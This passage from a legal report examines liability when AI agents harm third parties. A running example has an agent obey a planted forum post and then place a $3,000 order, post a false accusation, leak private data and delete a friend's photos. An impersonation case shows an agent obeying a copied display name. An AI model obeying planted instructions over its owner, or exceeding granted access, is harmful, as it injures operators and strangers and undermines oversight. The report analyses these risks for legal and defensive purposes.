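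*AutoRedClaw* found that Claude Code resisted planted text better than OpenClaw, but also lost a good deal of functionality. The two products differ in many ways, so the result doesn't show which safeguard helped. None of these studies switched confirmation steps, narrow permissions or sandboxing on and off while keeping everything else the same. A victim who says a confirmation step would have prevented the loss must therefore argue from the facts of the case.

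Shapira and colleagues describe a researcher who copied the display name of an agent's owner. In an existing chat channel, the agent detected that the account's permanent identification number was different and refused the researcher's requests. In a new private channel, it relied on the name alone and complied. Including the owner's permanent number in the agent's standing instructions would partly close this gap on Discord, according to the paper, though other services may not offer a reliable number to check.

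In another case, a researcher spent more than an hour pressing an agent to leave the server, until a single message from the owner ended the exchange. Human supervision worked there because the owner happened to be watching, whereas the operator in the running example was asleep.

Platform hosts can also take precautions, and some had large effects on Moltbook. In Ning Li's data, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, often less than a second apart. After Moltbook intervened, their share of activity fell to 0.5%. Other measures did little or may have backfired. Zerhoudi and colleagues saw no visible effect from a limit of 100 comments a day with a 20-second wait between them. The change that brought more spam, which introduced puzzles and looser rules on following, also came with a 160% rise in posts. These results concern spam and volume, and nobody measured whether any of the changes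 reduced harm to people outside the site.

### How records could link an act to an operator

Better records would make it easier to identify the operator. Three technical means work together here: identifiers show which agent made a request, delegation tokens show who authorised it, and logs preserve what happened. In the running example, an investigator could follow the $3,000 purchase back to the operator like this:

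1. **The shop identifies the software.** The simplest identifier is a name that the agent sends with each request, together with a published list of the internet addresses it uses. Any program can copy the name, so a stronger system adds a digital signature. The agent's company signs each request with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature against a public key that the company has published. A valid signature shows that the request came from a system holding the company's key and that nobody changed the signed parts on the way. It doesn't show which customer was using the agent.
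2. **The shop checks the operator's permission.** Instead of handing over a password, the operator logs in to the shop and approves a token, a digital permission that the shop can verify. It names the customer account and the agent, lists what the agent may do, and expires after a set time. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, an economic model of who should control such access, add that the account holder must be able to revoke the permission and that the agent must act under the holder's identity. With a spending limit of $200 in the token, the shop would have rejected the order.
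3. **The shop records the order.** Its log stores the time, the token and the goods. From the token, the shop can look up the customer account, and from there the name, card and delivery address.
4. **The harness records the session.** Its log shows what the agent read that night, what it sent to the model, what the model returned and which tool it then used. The model provider may hold a matching record of the exchange. If all the records share a request number, or at least have accurate times, the investigator can line them up.

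An agent that uses its owner's password breaks this chain at the second step. The shop sees an ordinary login and can't tell whether the owner or the agent placed the order. It can still find the account holder, who may then deny having done anything.

Only parts of this system are in use. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents that signed its web requests. Seven agents had stable names and published addresses that a website could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Some services offer tokens that limit an agent's access. For example, Shapira and colleagues note that an owner can give an OpenClaw agent read-only access to a Google calendar. But by default, an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can reach all the files, passwords and services on that computer.

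Logging has improved, and OpenClaw 2.0 brought better auditing in August 2026. Earlier that year, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) described a shortage of tools for finding out why an agent had misbehaved and for investigating attacks, although several companies and research groups were building them. Certified delegation, which would prevent platforms from turning away agents that meet set standards, is still only a proposal by Zhang and Xu. *Liability Frameworks for Agentic AI Systems* proposes compulsory logs for the most capable agents, and Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts use an agent's observable behaviour as evidence of human fault.

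### What the records cannot prove

Even complete records identify accounts and keys, not people. A thief with a stolen key produces the same valid signature as its owner, and the Moltbook breach exposed 1.5 million keys. A token shows that the operator gave the agent permission to shop, but not that the operator wanted these goods. The shop's log would look the same whether the operator told the agent to place the order or the agent chose to place it. Only the harness log could show the difference, but it is stored on the operator's computer, where the operator can delete it and an agent with full access can change it. A copy held by someone else would be more convincing evidence.

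The log also can't show why the model did what it did. It may show that the agent read the planted post and placed the order two minutes later, which suggests that the post led to the order. To test this, an expert would have to rerun the session many times with and without the post, using the same model and the same files. The provider may have withdrawn the model by the time of a trial.

The records also do not show who wrote the text that misled the agent. The harness log would preserve the planted post, and Moltbook's records would identify the account that published it, but in the running example that is a throwaway account that cannot be traced further.

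## How terms of service assign responsibility

Anyone who sets up an agent accepts contracts with the model provider, the harness developer and the platform host, usually without reading them. Each company uses its contract to shift risk towards the operator. These contracts largely settle liability between the operator and the companies, but they do much less to settle who is liable to a stranger harmed by the agent.

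### Moltbook's terms before and after March 2026

Moltbook's original five short rules made agents responsible for what they posted and expected owners to monitor and manage them, according to AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Making agents responsible gave victims no remedy, since an agent has no money and can't be sued.

Within days of agreeing to sell itself to Meta, Moltbook replaced these rules with full terms of service. Business Insider reported the change on 16 March 2026, according to Digital Today. Under the wording the press quoted that month, agents have no "legal eligibility" to use the site, and users are "solely responsible" for what their agents do or fail to do. AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules* quotes a further passage that makes users responsible for their agents "whether they act autonomously or otherwise" and regardless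 of intention. Under these terms, the operator in the running example is responsible for all four acts, even though the operator neither asked for nor approved any of them.

"Legal eligibility" probably means that an agent can't be a party to the contract, so its human operator has to be, though the phrase is not a standard legal term. Moltbook might then have to show that the operator accepted the terms, because the agent sends the first registration request and the operator gets involved only at verification.

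The minimum age is 13, so a 14-year-old could be "solely responsible" for an agent. US courts generally let minors cancel their contracts, and few 14-year-olds could pay damages anyway.

X, the social network that owners use to verify their Moltbook agents, has since made a similar change. Its terms have made users responsible for "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf" since 9 October 2026, according to its *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026).

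### What operators promise model providers

An operator who connects OpenClaw to Claude with a paid access key comes under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, even when using it at home. The version online in late November 2026 excludes consumer use. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, restrict the service to "professional or business purposes". Neither contract fits well when a private person uses an agent for errands, which could matter if that person later claims protection as a consumer.

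Anthropic's terms make the customer responsible for all activity under the account and for deciding when a human should review the model's output. Google's terms, which are more specific about agents, make customers "solely responsible" for what its agentic services do, for the access customers give them and for supervising them. Customers also must not automatically bypass any request for human confirmation, so an operator whose harness approves every request is in breach.

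OpenAI added similar rules for its own agent products, which it calls "dots and related agentic features". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for the agents' actions and the content they share. Users must set appropriate limits, review what the agent does, and quickly report mistaken purchases to their bank or payment provider. If one of these agents placed the unwanted $3,000 order, its owner would be expected to contact the bank first, not OpenAI. An OpenClaw agent that only calls OpenAI's model probably falls under OpenAI's general business agreement. The May 2025 version of that agreement makes the customer responsible for all activity under the account and all use of the model's output.

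The contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal bill, usually both the cost of a defence and any damages. Anthropic and OpenAI indemnify their business customers against intellectual-property claims, such as an author's copyright suit over generated text. Neither indemnity covers claims over a false accusation, leaked private data or a deleted folder.

The customer's promise in return is wider. Under Anthropic's business terms, the customer covers claims related to its inputs and to uses that break Anthropic's policies. In the running example, the harness sent the planted post to the model along with everything else the agent had read. The stranger's text therefore arguably became the operator's input, and the operator could owe Anthropic money because of an attack on the operator's own agent. The promise doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises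 from Anthropic's violation of the law, but the contract doesn't specify whether carelessness in training a model would count as a violation.

OpenAI's version leaves less room for argument. It covers claims related to the customer's applications or content, and the agreement treats inputs and outputs as customer content. The accusation on the forum is output, so on a plain reading the operator would have to indemnify OpenAI if the accused person sued OpenAI.

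Ordinary subscribers promise even more than businesses do. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, effective 8 October 2025, govern its Claude apps. They make users responsible for "all Actions" and warn that these may not "operate as you intended". Subscribers also indemnify Anthropic against any loss related to using the service, even if they broke no rule.

### Caps on what the companies owe

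A liability cap is the most that one party to a contract can recover from the other. The business terms of both Anthropic and OpenAI set it at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For Anthropic's consumer subscribers, the cap is six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. Google's general terms, which are separate from its Gemini terms for developers, set the cap at 12 months' fees or $200, according to an automated review by Terms.Law (2026).

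Suppose the operator in the running example pays Anthropic $20 a month to use its model. Even if Anthropic were entirely at fault, the operator could recover at most $240 of the $3,000 spent at the shop. Anthropic's business terms also exclude compensation for lost data, which would make it harder for the operator to recover any money paid to the friend for the deleted photos.

In both business contracts, the cap does not apply to indemnities. If the accused person won $50,000 from Anthropic and the operator's indemnity applied, the operator would owe the full $50,000. The companies' own promises about intellectual property are also uncapped, but they don't help with any of the four harms in the running example.

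Some of these clauses suit individuals poorly. Under Anthropic's business terms, whoever pays an indemnity controls the defence and chooses the lawyers. On paper, a hobbyist paying $20 a month who owed Anthropic an indemnity would run the company's defence in court. Anthropic's consumer terms avoid this by letting the company take over the defence.

### OpenClaw's licence and the rules of its marketplace

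OpenClaw uses the standard MIT licence, which is much shorter than any of these contracts. It provides the software "as is", without a warranty of any kind, and excludes the authors' and copyright holders' liability for any claim or damages. This protects the foundation and the thousands of outside contributors, at least against people who accepted the licence. Users pay no fees on which to base a cap, and they can recover nothing under the licence.

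The licence requires only that copies of the software keep the copyright notice and the licence text. It doesn't require an indemnity, so if a victim sued the OpenClaw Foundation and won, the foundation would have no claim against the operator under the licence and would have to rely on the general law about sharing damages.

OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* covers ClawHub, its marketplace for third-party skills. It bans skills that hide what they run, are meant to publish private information about people, or spend money "without clear human approval". ClawHub "may" remove such a skill, block its installation or ban its author, but the rules don't require it to check skills before listing them. They also contain no liability clause and no promise to compensate anyone. Like OpenClaw's written warnings about manipulation, the rules could still help a victim show that the danger was foreseeable.

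### The chain of promises

| Document and version | Responsibility for the agent | Indemnity | Most the operator can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business terms, November 2026 | Customer answers for all account activity | Customer covers claims over inputs and policy breaches; Anthropic covers intellectual-property claims | 12 months' fees, except under the indemnity |
| Anthropic, consumer terms, October 2025 | User answers for "all Actions" | User covers claims related to any use | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
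| OpenAI, business agreement, May 2025 | Customer answers for all account activity | Customer covers claims over its applications and content; OpenAI covers intellectual-property claims | 12 months' payments, except under the indemnity or for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| OpenClaw, MIT licence | Authors exclude all liability | None | Nothing |
| OpenClaw, ClawHub rules | Publishers must keep to the content rules | None in the rules | No cap in the rules |
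| Moltbook, terms as quoted in March 2026 | User "solely responsible" | Not reported | Not reported |

### Victims who never agreed to anything

A contract ordinarily binds only the people who made it. The person accused on the forum and the stranger whose private data appeared there have no agreement with the model provider, the OpenClaw Foundation or Moltbook about this agent. They can sue any of the three regardless of the liability caps, the arbitration clauses or the words "solely responsible" in the terms of service. They still need a legal ground for the claim, which comes from the general law.

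Some terms of service disclaim liability even to people who never accepted them. X's terms, as reproduced by the contract tracker ConductAtlas, deny liability "to you or others" for what users do, and those "others" include people without an X account. X may well owe them nothing, but that would have to follow from a statute or a court's reading of the law rather than from the terms.

The shop has its own contract with the operator, through the customer account, and that contract bars agents. The shop may therefore have a direct claim for breach, regardless of what the operator agreed with anyone else. The friend presumably accepted the storage company's terms when opening the photo folder. Those terms could limit the friend's claim against the storage company, but not a claim against the operator.

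Some victims will happen to have signed a relevant contract. The accused person might pay for a Claude subscription, for example, and the liability cap in Anthropic's consumer terms applies to damages "in any way related to" its services. Anthropic could argue that this includes harm done by another customer's agent. A court might well find it surprising that someone who subscribed for help with emails had given up a defamation claim. The same problem could arise if an agent on X attacks someone who has an account there. Terms that X introduced in January 2026 limit damages to $100, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

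An indemnity, which requires the operator to reimburse the model provider, doesn't reduce what a victim can recover from the provider. Suppose a court orders the provider to pay a victim $50,000. The provider pays, then demands the money from the operator, who has only $5,000, so the provider loses $45,000. If the victim had sued only the operator, that loss would have fallen on the victim. An indemnity from a private person is worth no more than that person's assets, and nothing if nobody can find the person. For this reason, making the operator responsible in the terms of service does little to stop a well-advised victim from looking for a way to sue the provider.

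The terms can still affect a case as evidence. A victim can't enforce OpenAI's requirement that oversight suit the task, but could cite it to show what a careful operator does. For example, an operator would have trouble justifying letting an agent with a payment card run all night without a spending limit.

### Terms that a court may refuse to enforce

Even between the companies and the operator, some contract terms may be unenforceable. According to an analysis by ConductAtlas, a compliance tracker, broad indemnities in consumer contracts may be open to challenge under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, which prohibits terms that create a significant imbalance to a consumer's detriment. ConductAtlas also says that US courts generally enforce such indemnities between businesses, but that California courts have sometimes limited those they found unconscionable in consumer contracts.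 Its analysis is a general assessment, not a ruling about an AI agent.

Because the terms exclude consumer use, a private OpenClaw operator who accepted them would first have to show that they count as a consumer. Courts may look at how the person actually used the service, and booking errands from a home computer doesn't look like business use.

No contract can exclude certain kinds of liability. California law governs Anthropic's business terms for customers outside Europe, and the state's Civil Code doesn't let a party exempt itself from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. EU law prohibits manufacturers from contracting out of product liability. Anthropic acknowledges in its consumer terms that some exclusions "may not apply to you", and X says its choice of Irish law doesn't remove protections that European users cannot waive.

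If a court strikes out an unfair term, the operator benefits first. Without the cap, the operator could recover more than $240 from the model provider. Without the indemnity, the provider couldn't pass the accused person's $50,000 claim on to the operator. The accused person's claim would stay the same size.

### Who controls the agent

The companies' main reason for these terms is that users control what agents can do. OpenAI holds users responsible because they decide what "access, authority, and instructions" to give an agent. Google's *Gemini Enterprise* terms similarly make business customers responsible for configuring, authorising and supervising agents, and for everything the agents do. Price is another reason. Anthropic tells consumers that it wouldn't offer the service on these terms without the limits on its liability, which is plausible because the product can email anyone but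 costs a few dollars a month.

The control argument is strong where the harm depends on access, as with the card and the mailbox in the running example. Operators often manage access badly. Gizmodo reported that the security company SecurityScorecard found at least 220,000 OpenClaw installations exposed through faulty settings.

Critics answer that the operator controls only part of the agent. A customer can't inspect a commercial model to find out why it obeys a planted instruction, and can't repair it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ban reverse engineering in their terms, so even trying would breach the contract. According to Gizmodo, the companies make users responsible for their agents because they don't want to be responsible themselves.

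The ban probably makes little practical difference, because hardly any private operator could fix a language model even with full access to its weights. But that inability supports the critics' main point. The operator in the running example could have set up a spending limit and a separate mailbox in an afternoon, whereas only the provider could have made the model better at recognising a planted instruction. Under these contracts, the operator bears most of the cost when the model fails to recognise one.

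## Liability of the operator under existing law

The operator is usually the easiest of the four parties to connect to the harm because the operator chose the agent's tools, wrote its instructions and gave it the credentials. Courts don't appear to have ruled on a private person's agent that followed instructions planted by a stranger, so lawyers have to work from older rules on contracts, bank cards and negligence. In the running example, a contract can oblige even a careful operator to pay for the $3,000 purchase, whereas the victims of the accusation, the leak and the deletion normally have to prove fault.

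### Whether the order binds the operator

American law recognized contracts made by computers long before language models could make purchases. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a model statute, in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or looked at the terms. An electronic agent is any program that a person uses to start or answer a transaction without reviewing it. The operator's AI agent and an online shop's checkout system both fit that definition.

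The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule for interstate commerce that also applies in New York. Nobody can reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Neither statute settles when an action is attributable. UETA leaves that to other law, but its official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. They treat a computer that reorders stock automatically the same as an employee who types out an order.

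The drafters were thinking of programs that follow preset rules, but they foresaw software that might learn from experience and rewrite its own instructions. They suggested that courts could then interpret the definition to fit such software, but didn't specify whether the new interpretation should make the user more or less responsible.

An operator could argue that the order was the stranger's act, because the comments accept fraud, forgery and hacking as reasons not to attribute an order to the person named on it. But in the running example, nobody stole the card or the login. The operator gave both to the agent, which placed the order. The shop would compare the agent to an employee whom a caller tricks into ordering printers. In that case, the employer must deal with the seller and try to find the caller. The employee seems a closer comparison than the hacker, though no court has had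 to decide the question.

UETA's error rules give an operator limited help when its AI agent makes a mistake. Section 10 lets an individual cancel an order after making an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, if the agent gave no chance to correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. This rule covers only human errors. The comments call a mistake by the electronic agent itself a "system error", which normally falls under the general law of mistake.

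US courts rarely release someone from a contract because of a one-sided mistake unless the other side had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. They also won't release a party who bore the risk of the mistake. A shop has no reason to suspect a mistake in an order for $3,000 of ordinary goods, though it might in an order for 200 identical kettles. A shop could also argue that anyone who lets an agent shop unattended has accepted the risk of bad orders.

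In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered how the law of mistake applies to contracts made by trading programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. After an oversight cut its pricing program off from outside market data, B2C2's trading program sold ether to other customers at an emergency price its programmer had set in advance, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day and later argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price. The majority held that the relevant state of mind was the programmer's, from the writing of the program until the trade. B2C2's programmer hadn't set the price to exploit a mistake, so Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

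The programs in *Quoine* always gave the same output for the same input. The majority's test would be hard to apply to a language model, since nobody decides its orders in advance. In the running example, however, the relevant program is the shop's checkout. Its programmer knew nothing of the planted post, so the operator would probably lose.

### When the agent goes beyond its instructions

A principal is often still bound when a human agent disobeys instructions. The principal is bound by acts within the agent's actual authority, meaning what the principal told or allowed the agent to do, and by acts within the agent's apparent authority. According to the law firm FKKS, apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority to act and the belief comes from something the principal said or did. A private spending limit therefore doesn't protect the principal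 against a seller who had no way of knowing about it. An AI agent's limits are often in instruction files that sellers can't read.

However, the agent's own assurance of its authority is not enough. In the Davos case, the organisers would have to show that Heyneman himself made a promise of 24,000 francs look authorised, for example by letting the agent text people in his name.

Apparent authority is a poor fit for the running example, because the shop saw an ordinary login and presumably thought the customer was ordering personally. Attributing the order to the account holder leads to the same result more simply. If the agent had presented a token limited to $200, the shop could hardly have believed that the operator had authorised $3,000.

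Businesses find it even harder to deny responsibility for their software when customers rely on it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount after buying a ticket, although another page on the website ruled this out. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

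This was a small-claims ruling about carelessness, not about a contract made by software, and it doesn't bind other courts. Its reasoning applies most easily to a company that speaks to customers through its own website. Some businesses accept responsibility for their software's mistakes without a ruling. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions an entrepreneur who honoured the wrong prices his software had quoted.

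German law takes a similar view of automated statements. In a 2012 case about an online flight booking, the Federal Court of Justice held that the person or company using a computer system makes the declaration, not the system.

The operator in the running example therefore probably owes the shop $3,000, even though no person chose the goods. The operator could still reduce the loss by quickly asking the shop to cancel the order or by using its returns policy. A consumer in the EU can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. Keeping the goods would weaken the operator's position, because a court could treat it as ratification (approval after the event). The shop's claim that the operator broke its ban on agents is probably worth little if the shop received full payment, although liability under computer-access statutes is a separate question.

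### Whether the bank must refund the payment

In its terms, OpenAI tells users to report an agent's mistaken purchases to their bank. The bank may well refuse a refund, because the rules on unauthorised payments mainly protect people whose cards or passwords are obtained by someone else without permission.

| Payment | When it is unauthorised | The most the customer bears if it is |
|---|---|---|
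| US debit card or bank transfer | Someone else started it without actual authority, and the customer got no benefit | $50 with prompt notice of a lost or stolen card, then $500, and more after long delays |
| US credit card | Someone else used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the customer got no benefit | $50 |
| EU payment | The customer did not consent to it in the agreed way | Usually €50, but the whole loss after gross negligence |

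Regulation E, the US rule for debit cards and bank transfers, has an exception that matters for agents. A transfer is not unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorised. In the official commentary's example, a relative or co-worker goes beyond what the customer allowed, and the customer is fully liable for the transfers.

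Regulation E's wording fits software awkwardly because it defines "person" as a human being or an organisation. If the agent is a tool, the operator probably made the transfer. The operator could reply that the author of the planted post made it, and that the operator never gave that author the card. This is a serious argument, but it fails if the operator keeps the goods, because a transfer counts as unauthorised only if the customer receives no benefit from it.

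Credit cards come under Regulation Z, and courts have been similarly strict with people who lend them. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), an Alabama cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held that the cardholder had authorised the use of the card and was liable for the excess too. A spending limit written in an agent's instruction file looks much like the limit Martin gave his associate verbally.

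In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive requires the bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record showing use of the correct card details isn't necessarily enough. But the customer must take reasonable steps to keep security credentials safe, and bears the whole loss if they fail to do so through gross negligence. The directive's preamble gives the example of keeping credentials next to the card in a form that others can easily find. A bank could compare that to keeping a password in a plain text file that an agent reads on a public forum.

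European operators get some protection from a rule that most online payments must be approved with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. An agent can't press the approval button on the operator's phone, though it might read a code sent by email. If the payment was unauthorised and the bank didn't ask for this approval, an honest customer bears none of the loss.

### Why an employer's liability does not carry over

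US agency law, as summarized in the American Law Institute's influential *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), does not make operators vicariously liable for their AI agents as employers are for their employees. The *Restatement* defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it, and software has no legal capacity to agree to anything. The commentary describes programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways that nobody anticipated.

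Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to apply agency law directly to software. They would use it to identify problems that engineers should prevent, such as an agent exceeding its authority, partly by building interfaces that restrict what a program can request. This approach could have stopped the $3,000 order, but it doesn't settle who should pay when the engineering fails.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let a job applicant sue Workday, which makes screening software, as an agent of the employers that used it. Derek Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was rejected every time, once less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent", and the employers had allegedly delegated the rejection of candidates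 to Workday. Lin saw no reason to distinguish between delegating that function to software and delegating it to a human.

The agent that might be liable in *Mobley* is Workday the company, not its software. Lin was also interpreting particular statutes and deciding only whether the claims could proceed. Still, her order is useful to victims because she rejected the idea that a company can escape responsibility by handing a decision to a machine. She asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly programmed its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. She observed that without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination, because the employers wouldn't have known about it.

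The case is still some way from a final decision. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin let claims under California law proceed and held that Workday would be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked the court to break up that group and refuse a wider class action. Workday argues that recruiters made the decisions and that its software may never have scored most of these applicants. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

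A court could still hold operators liable by analogy with employers. Employers usually escape liability only when an employee sets the job aside for a personal purpose, which judges call a frolic. An employee deceived by a stranger is normally still trying to do the job. By that reasoning, the accusation would fall within the agent's task of keeping up with the forum, and the purchase within its errands. It is less clear whether the deletion would fall within any of the agent's tasks.

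The analogy is incomplete because an employer is liable for a wrong that the employee committed, and many wrongs depend on what the employee knew or intended. A court would first need a way to judge the software's conduct. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin have proposed an objective standard for this, but it is not yet settled law.

If an AI agent is treated as a tool, its operator can't blame the software as if it were another person. The operator still isn't automatically liable, because most claims require fault. A crash victim, for example, must normally show that the driver was careless.

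### The operator's own carelessness

Negligence is the most promising general claim against an operator. In California, for example, people are liable for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", a rule the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted when it considered a bill on AI and liability. A victim could argue that the operator was careless in choosing what the agent could access, in instructing it, or in leaving it unattended overnight.

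Access is the easiest of these to prove. The operator could have given the agent its own mailbox, which would have kept it away from the friend's photos and the stranger's data. The danger was also foreseeable, because OpenClaw had warned in writing about manipulation.

An agent that cannot open a mailbox cannot expose its contents, however the model responds to a planted post. It is harder to prove that a better instruction would have prevented the harm. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares this kind of problem to medical malpractice, where courts already deal with treatments that might not have helped. It concludes that tort law needs targeted changes for AI agents rather than a complete overhaul.

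Supervision is a less convincing precaution, because the main attraction of an agent is that it works while its owner does something else. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring may not be effective for AI agents because they act quickly and at scale, and make decisions that people cannot interpret. A court might accept that nobody can watch every session but still ask why an unattended agent had the power to delete files.

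The operator would blame whoever planted the post. A stranger's deliberate wrong can relieve a careless defendant of liability, but usually not if the risk of that wrong is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Someone who leaves a shop unlocked overnight, for example, can't easily blame the thief. If the operator took sensible precautions and the attack was unusual, its defence is much stronger, and a negligence claim may fail, leaving the victim uncompensated. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk.

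European countries have their own tort laws, which don't all require fault. German law generally does. French law makes people liable, even without fault, for damage done by things in their custody, but lawyers disagree about whether this covers intangible things such as software.

### What California no longer lets operators argue

California bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Assembly Bill 316 added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A private person running OpenClaw at home has used AI, so the rule covers the operator as well as the companies.

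The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted. The ban doesn't create a new claim, and victims must still prove an existing one. According to the legislation database AGORA, defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The operator in the running example can't argue that the agent alone caused the harm, but can argue that the attack was unforeseeable or that the model provider should have trained the model better. The banned defence and the permitted argument about foreseeability may sometimes differ only in wording, since evidence that the agent behaved in a wholly unexpected way could support either.

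A victim could recover much less when fault is shared. In California personal-injury cases, each defendant at fault can owe all the economic losses but only a proportionate share of non-economic losses such as distress. Suppose a court applies this rule to a claim by the stranger whose private data the agent posted, and finds $2,000 in expenses and $10,000 in distress. If it assigns 30% of the fault to the operator and 70% to the author of the planted post, the operator owes all $2,000 in expenses and $3,000 for distress. The victim can't collect the other $7,000 because nobody can find the author.

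### The false accusation

Defamation plaintiffs in the United States have to prove fault. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person has had to show that the defendant was negligent or worse about whether the statement was true, at least where it concerns a matter of public interest. Public officials and public figures must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That standard depends on the defendant's actual state of mind, so carelessness is not enough.

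The operator in the running example was asleep and had never heard the accusation. If the accused person is a public figure, the claim will probably fail for the night of the post. Knowing that language models sometimes make things up is unlikely to amount to serious doubt about a particular statement the operator hadn't seen.

A private person has a better chance of holding the operator liable. Under American law, a negligent act can count as publication, so the operator need not have meant to publish the post. The victim could argue that a careful person wouldn't let an agent write about named people on a public forum without review, especially a forum known for planted instructions. The operator would answer that nothing in the agent's task suggested it would make accusations. That answer would be much weaker if the agent's instructions had included pushing back against critics, as MJ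 Rathbun's did.

Once the operator has read the accusation in the morning and has reason to think it is false, they can no longer plead ignorance. American law can hold people liable for refusing to remove defamatory material that they know is on their property, though it is less clear how far this applies to an online post. Deleting the comment at once is therefore the operator's best protection. MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent running for six days, which would be harder to explain.

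The operator may also have a defence under Section 230, which protects both online services and their users when they pass on content that somebody else supplied. The California Supreme Court applied it in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) to a woman who had reposted another person's article. If the agent copied the accusation word for word from the planted post, the operator could argue that the stranger supplied it. That argument is much weaker if the model composed the accusation itself.

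In England, the person accused in the post would have to show that it caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation, but not that the operator was negligent. The operator would then need a defence.

### The stranger's private data

Whether the operator is liable for the leaked data depends heavily on where the operator lives. In the United States, the tort of publicising private facts covers publishing highly offensive private details that are of no legitimate public concern. It normally applies to deliberate disclosure, and the operator disclosed nothing deliberately. The remaining claim is negligence, but many courts won't award damages for worry alone. The claim is stronger if the stranger can show a financial loss, such as money taken with leaked bank details.

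An operator in the EU faces a greater risk. The General Data Protection Regulation exempts purely personal or household activities, an exemption that probably covers an ordinary private mailbox. But in *Lindqvist* (2003), which involved a Swedish church volunteer who had described her colleagues on a web page, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing to the whole internet falls outside that exemption. If the operator counts as having determined why and how the agent processed data, the stranger can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The operator then avoids liability only by proving that they were "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

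The operator isn't automatically excused because someone else planted the post. After hackers stole the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an attack by outsiders doesn't by itself free whoever controls the data from liability. The operator could argue that they never decided to publish anything. A court would have to decide whether choosing the agent, giving it the mailbox and connecting it to a public forum amounted to that decision. If it did, the claim over the leak is probably the easiest of the three tort claims to win in the EU.

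### The friend's photos

The friend can easily show that the operator was careless but may still recover little. The operator gave the agent a login that let it delete someone else's files, although none of its errands required that. But US courts disagree about whether purely digital files count as property in a negligence claim. The older claims for taking or interfering with another person's property require an intentional act, and the operator didn't intend the deletion. In Germany, ownership is also an awkward basis for a claim, because the photos were on a storage company's servers.

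Even if the friend wins, the damages may be small because the photos have almost no market value. Courts sometimes award the cost of restoring lost property or its value to the owner, but they are reluctant to compensate for sentimental value. The operator could also argue that the friend should have kept a copy or shared the folder without permission to delete. The friend should first ask the storage company whether it can restore the folder, since many services keep deleted files for a few weeks.

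## Liability of the platform host under existing law

A victim who can't find the agent's operator, or whose operator has no money, will probably seek compensation from the forum's host. The host can usually argue that somebody else supplied the harmful words. In the United States, that defense tends to succeed even if the host ignored a complaint. In the EU, it works only until the host knows about the illegal content, and since December 2025 it may not work at all for personal data. Legislators wrote both sets of rules for human users, and courts have hardly begun to apply them to forums of agents.

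### What Section 230 protects

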